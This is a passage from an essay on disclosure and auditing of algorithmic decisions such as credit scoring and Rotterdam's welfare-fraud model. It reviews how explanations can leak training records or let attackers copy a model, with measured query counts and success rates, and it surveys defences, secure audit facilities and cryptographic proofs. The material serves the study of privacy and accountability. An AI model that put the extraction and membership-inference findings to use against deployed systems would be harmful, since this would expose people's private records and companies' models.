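Showing people the most influential training examples is much riskier because it reveals other people's records directly. In some experiments with many features, an attacker could recover almost the entire training set. Members of minorities faced the highest risk because unusual records tend to have more influence. A lender should therefore not send an applicant a list of the past loans that shaped her score, but it could show the list to an auditor.

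*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of such attacks. In one study, counterfactuals for home equity loans helped an attacker identify 5.13% of the training records, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If half the candidate records were in the training data, a flagged record would have an 84% chance of being there. If only 1% were, the chance would be about 5%. The same kind of attack performed close to random guessing in several tests on census and diabetes data. In a different study, on recordings of brain activity, access to counterfactuals raised the attacker's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

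Oksuz and colleagues warn that a successful attack that uses explanations does not prove that the explanations caused the leak. One of the strongest attacks in their review also beat older methods when its inventors ran it without explanations. A fair test compares the same attacker with and without explanations.

An explanation can also reveal private data about the person it concerns, even if her data were never used for training. Researchers have reconstructed people's private inputs from the Shapley values for their predictions, in tests that included commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. For linear regression with exact Shapley values, the reconstruction can be perfect. A lender should store and share an applicant's attributions as carefully as her application.

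### Copying a model through its explanations

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, show that gradients quickly reveal the model that produced them. For a linear model, a single gradient contains all the weights. For a simple neural network with one hidden layer, they prove that the number of gradients needed does not depend on the number of input features. Here are two measured savings from the review by Oksuz and colleagues:

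| Task and accuracy of the copy | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 95% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small photographs, 81% | 2.5 million | 20 million |

Counterfactuals also make a model easier to copy, because each one shows where the decision changes. On census data, 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

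An applicant who receives one letter cannot use it to copy the model. The risk comes from online services that explain as many cases as a user submits. Following the advice to give people several diverse counterfactuals increases this risk, because greater diversity makes copying easier. A company may lose money if a competitor copies its model, but a consumer group could use a copy to look for discrimination. The group would have to confirm anything it found on the original, because a copy that agrees with the original 93% of the time could still be wrong about the people being studied.

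### Defences that cover part of the problem

Differentially private training adds noise so that no single training record can change the model by much. This limits what explanations computed from the model alone can reveal about that record. Such training does not protect an applicant whose explanation reveals her own data, and it does not stop anyone from copying the model. In practice, the noise can make the model and its explanations considerably worse.

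*DeepLeak* (2026) changes the explanation instead, by clipping large values, masking some of them or adding noise. Oksuz and colleagues report that these changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5–95% across 15 explanation methods and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. The tests used images, so a lender would have to repeat them on credit data.

Other defences leave obvious gaps. In one study, slightly perturbing the explanations changed a copied model's accuracy by no more than 0.65 percentage points. In another, a defence that disguised the model's confidence scores left the explanations unchanged, and membership attacks that used the explanations still reached an AUC of 0.872–0.885. Query limits slow a copier down, but the copier can spread queries over many accounts. Adding formal privacy protection to a counterfactual generator worked better. It brought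 copying close to the level possible without counterfactuals and kept some of their value to users.

Adding noise to protect privacy also creates a problem for accountability, because it makes the explanation less faithful. If a letter gave the wrong principal reason, the lender could blame the noise. The lender should therefore keep the exact explanation for the regulator, along with a record of how it altered the version it sent.

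### Gaming and trade secrets

Public authorities often refuse to disclose a model's criteria because people might game them. A Dutch ministry used this argument to keep secret the risk model of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. The ministry said that lawbreakers "would know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate", according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*.

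Rotterdam made much the same argument. The journalists replied that people could hardly change most of the characteristics in its model, and could not change their age, which mattered most. This reply is incomplete because, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the model also counted how often someone had emailed the city, and anyone could send fewer emails. Still, the model had little accuracy to lose to gaming, since the city's own evaluation found it just 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

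Lenders welcome some of the ways applicants respond to published criteria. An applicant who learns that missed payments count may start paying on time, which improves her score and makes her a safer borrower. If she learns that the model counts credit cards, she may cancel one, which improves her score without making her any safer. A lender would like to disclose only features like missed payments, but when it denies credit, American law does not let it leave a principal reason out of the notice just because people could exploit it.

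When disclosure involves trade secrets, it matters who sees them, because a regulator can examine a secret without publishing it. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues think that a description of the training procedure reveals more intellectual property than the training data or the model does. They also note that smaller companies risk more by publishing a model's design, because competitors can afford to train models as small as theirs.

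### What single explanations hide

One argument for fuller disclosure is that it can reveal patterns that no single decision can show. In the Rotterdam tests, the highest-scoring tenth of people counted as high risk. Women's share of that group was 1.13 times their share of everyone scored, and men's was 0.90 times theirs, so the model flagged about 11.3% of women and 9.0% of men. A woman who learns only why the model flagged her cannot see this difference.

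Recipients could try to find the gap between women and men by comparing their outcomes, but they would need the outcomes of about 1,400 women and 1,400 men, chosen at random, for a gap of this size to reach twice its standard error. Someone with access to the model can change the sex in each record and compare the two scores for the same person, which removes most of the chance variation.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe areas of American law, including employment, housing and jury selection, in which statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a group can be enough to make the decision-maker explain itself. A claimant who can get only the reasons for her own case may be unable to produce those statistics.

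The provider also chooses what an individual explanation shows, whereas an examiner with access to the model can make that choice herself.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because the choice of queries biases the result. An auditor who has the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, study the computation, and train the model further to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts do not trigger. Documentation and training data help her decide what to test. Casper and colleagues accept that wider access increases the risk of leaks, and propose technical, physical and legal safeguards.

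Cen and colleagues instead ask for the minimum access that a given purpose requires. They compare querying a model to a crash test, which shows how a car performs without anyone having to inspect every part. Access to the training data will not show whether a hiring system treats men and women differently, because the same data can produce a fair or an unfair model. The untrained model shows the inputs and how the parts fit together, but only the trained model can show how the system behaves, and querying it is often enough.

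They also admit that one can learn little from the trained model about the choices made in building it, which a person contesting a decision may want to examine. They therefore recommend adding limited access to the data and the training procedure where the purpose requires it.

I think minimum disclosure is the right starting point when someone can state the question in advance, such as whether postcode affects the score. It works badly when nobody knows what is wrong, because an auditor would have to name a fault to get access to the data but could find the fault only with that access. A better rule would let her begin with queries and documentation and give her a right to further disclosure when she can't answer a question that arises from the results.

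Query limits also need to be set carefully. Cen and colleagues suggest that a cap may be appropriate because an auditor with enough queries could reconstruct the model. But the watermark test described earlier needed about 20,000 queries for ten features, so a low cap could make such an audit impossible. Wider access doesn't guarantee a good audit either. In the AuditBench experiment, tools that used a model's internals added little for auditors who already had good ways of querying it.

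### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam's model shows what each level of access can reveal. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years obtaining the material and published its findings with WIRED in March 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the tests in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Investigators might check recipients' bank statements or search their homes, and people could lose their benefits over small errors. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

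The city answered the journalists' first request with the source code, a list of the inputs with their importance, its evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. They got the model file only after another year of negotiation and an appeal hearing. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent a chart of each variable instead. The file containing the charts included the real records in its code, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city later confirmed that it had sent the records by mistake.

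Some recipients also got something close to an individual explanation. At the journalists' suggestion, they used the GDPR to request their own scores and the variables behind them. One man found that his mental health struggles had contributed to his score as a variable. He could object to that or correct mistakes in his file, but he could not learn from it how the model treated other people.

To measure the effect of sex on the model's scores, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the dataset, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Scores were on average almost 0.02 higher in the female copy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the actual men and women was only 0.01, so other characteristics had offset part of the effect of sex.

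Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed the data to give everyone one child and left everything else the same, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the over-representation came from other traits that parents tend to share. Poor Dutch had a much larger effect, making a person about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as someone with good Dutch. The profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

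Here is the least access that would probably have been enough for some of the findings:

| Finding | Access needed |
|---|---|
| One man's mental health history counted against him | His own file |
| The inputs included comments on people's appearance | The list of inputs |
| The model was only 50% more accurate than random selection | The city's evaluations |
| The developers had written a test for bias that the city did not use | The source code, and an answer from the city |
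| Poor Dutch greatly increased the chance of an investigation | The model file, or enough queries |
| The data contained 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have been representative | The training data, or a detailed chart of ages |
| Whether the model wrongly accused women more often than men | The fraud result for each person, which the city withheld |

The training data included very few young people, which mattered because age was the most important input and the model gave young people high scores. Neither explanations of individual scores nor ordinary queries would have revealed this shortage. But the city had meant to send a chart of every variable anyway, and a chart of ages might have been enough to show the shortage without disclosing anyone's record.

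The source code also made the tests more realistic. Together with the data, it helped the journalists find more than 130 rules that link the inputs, such as that a parent must have at least one child. A tester with only query access could easily submit profiles of people who cannot exist and draw conclusions from their scores.

Even with this much access, nobody could check whether the people the model flagged more often had also broken the rules more often, because the fraud results were missing. About half the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, so the exact rates from the tests may not hold for the whole city. Rotterdam nevertheless accepted the overall findings. It said its own similar assessments had found bias, and that it had suspended the model in 2021 when it couldn't remove that bias. France's social security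 agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias.

The journalists considered the model file essential and the training data useful but not essential, which supports the argument for minimum access, at least for the questions they began with. They published the model with a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one, and decided to delete the real records. The synthetic data mostly gave similar results, but in a plain comparison of men and women, the synthetic men were slightly more likely to be flagged. When only sex changed, women again fared worse. Synthetic data can therefore be good enough for testing one input and still mislead people about the real population.

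The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that these findings were published six years after the model was introduced. By then, the city had stopped using it. People who lost benefits in 2018 needed someone who had the right to see the model at the time.

### Review without publication

A court or regulator can examine secret material and disclose only its conclusions. The Court of Justice adopted this approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where it let the authority or court decide how much the customer could see. This protects the company, but the customer cannot check the reasoning. American courts sometimes reduce this problem by letting the other side's lawyers and experts see confidential documents under a protective order.

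A secure facility lets an outside auditor run her own tests without taking the material away. Rotterdam discussed this with the journalists, who would have worked in the city's "basement" on a computer with no network connection, tested the real training data, and left with aggregate results. At another point, the city agreed to create synthetic data so that they could train a similar model, but it could then have said that its own model behaved differently. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city backed out each time an agreement seemed close.

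Most of the published tests could have been run in the basement facility, without any personal records leaving the building. For such a facility to work, auditors need a legal right to enter and choose their own tests. Someone must also check the results before they leave the building, because an average for a group of two people can reveal both of them.

### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography can let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. The lender first publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to one version. When it scores an applicant, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, a short file showing that the committed model gives 70 for her data. She or a regulator can check the proof without learning the weights. If every applicant gets a proof tied to the same hash, the lender cannot secretly use a harsher model for some of them.

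In principle, the lender could also prove that changing the sex listed in 10,000 test applications never altered a decision. The regulator would have to choose the applications, because the lender could otherwise pick ones that make the model look fair. Like the proofs of training data described earlier, this proof would only confirm a computation, so it couldn't show that the applicant's payment record is correct or that the threshold of 50 is reasonable.

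Producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model. The computation is manageable for a small scoring model but very demanding for a large language model. These proofs are still mainly a research tool, and none of the duties to explain credit decisions discussed earlier requires them.

### Outside evaluators of large developers

The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. The Office can request access to a model through an interface or by other technical means, and may ask for source code.

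California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors but does not require an independent audit. A reader can learn whether a company used outside assessors without learning what they were allowed to see.

Some developers also voluntarily let outside evaluators test their models. These evaluators may get better access than any law would give them, but they usually depend on the company to invite them back. Their reports should state what access they had, which requests the company refused, and whether the company could remove findings before publication. If it could, the public may see only the findings the company chose to release, just as a loan applicant may see only the explanation the lender chose to send.
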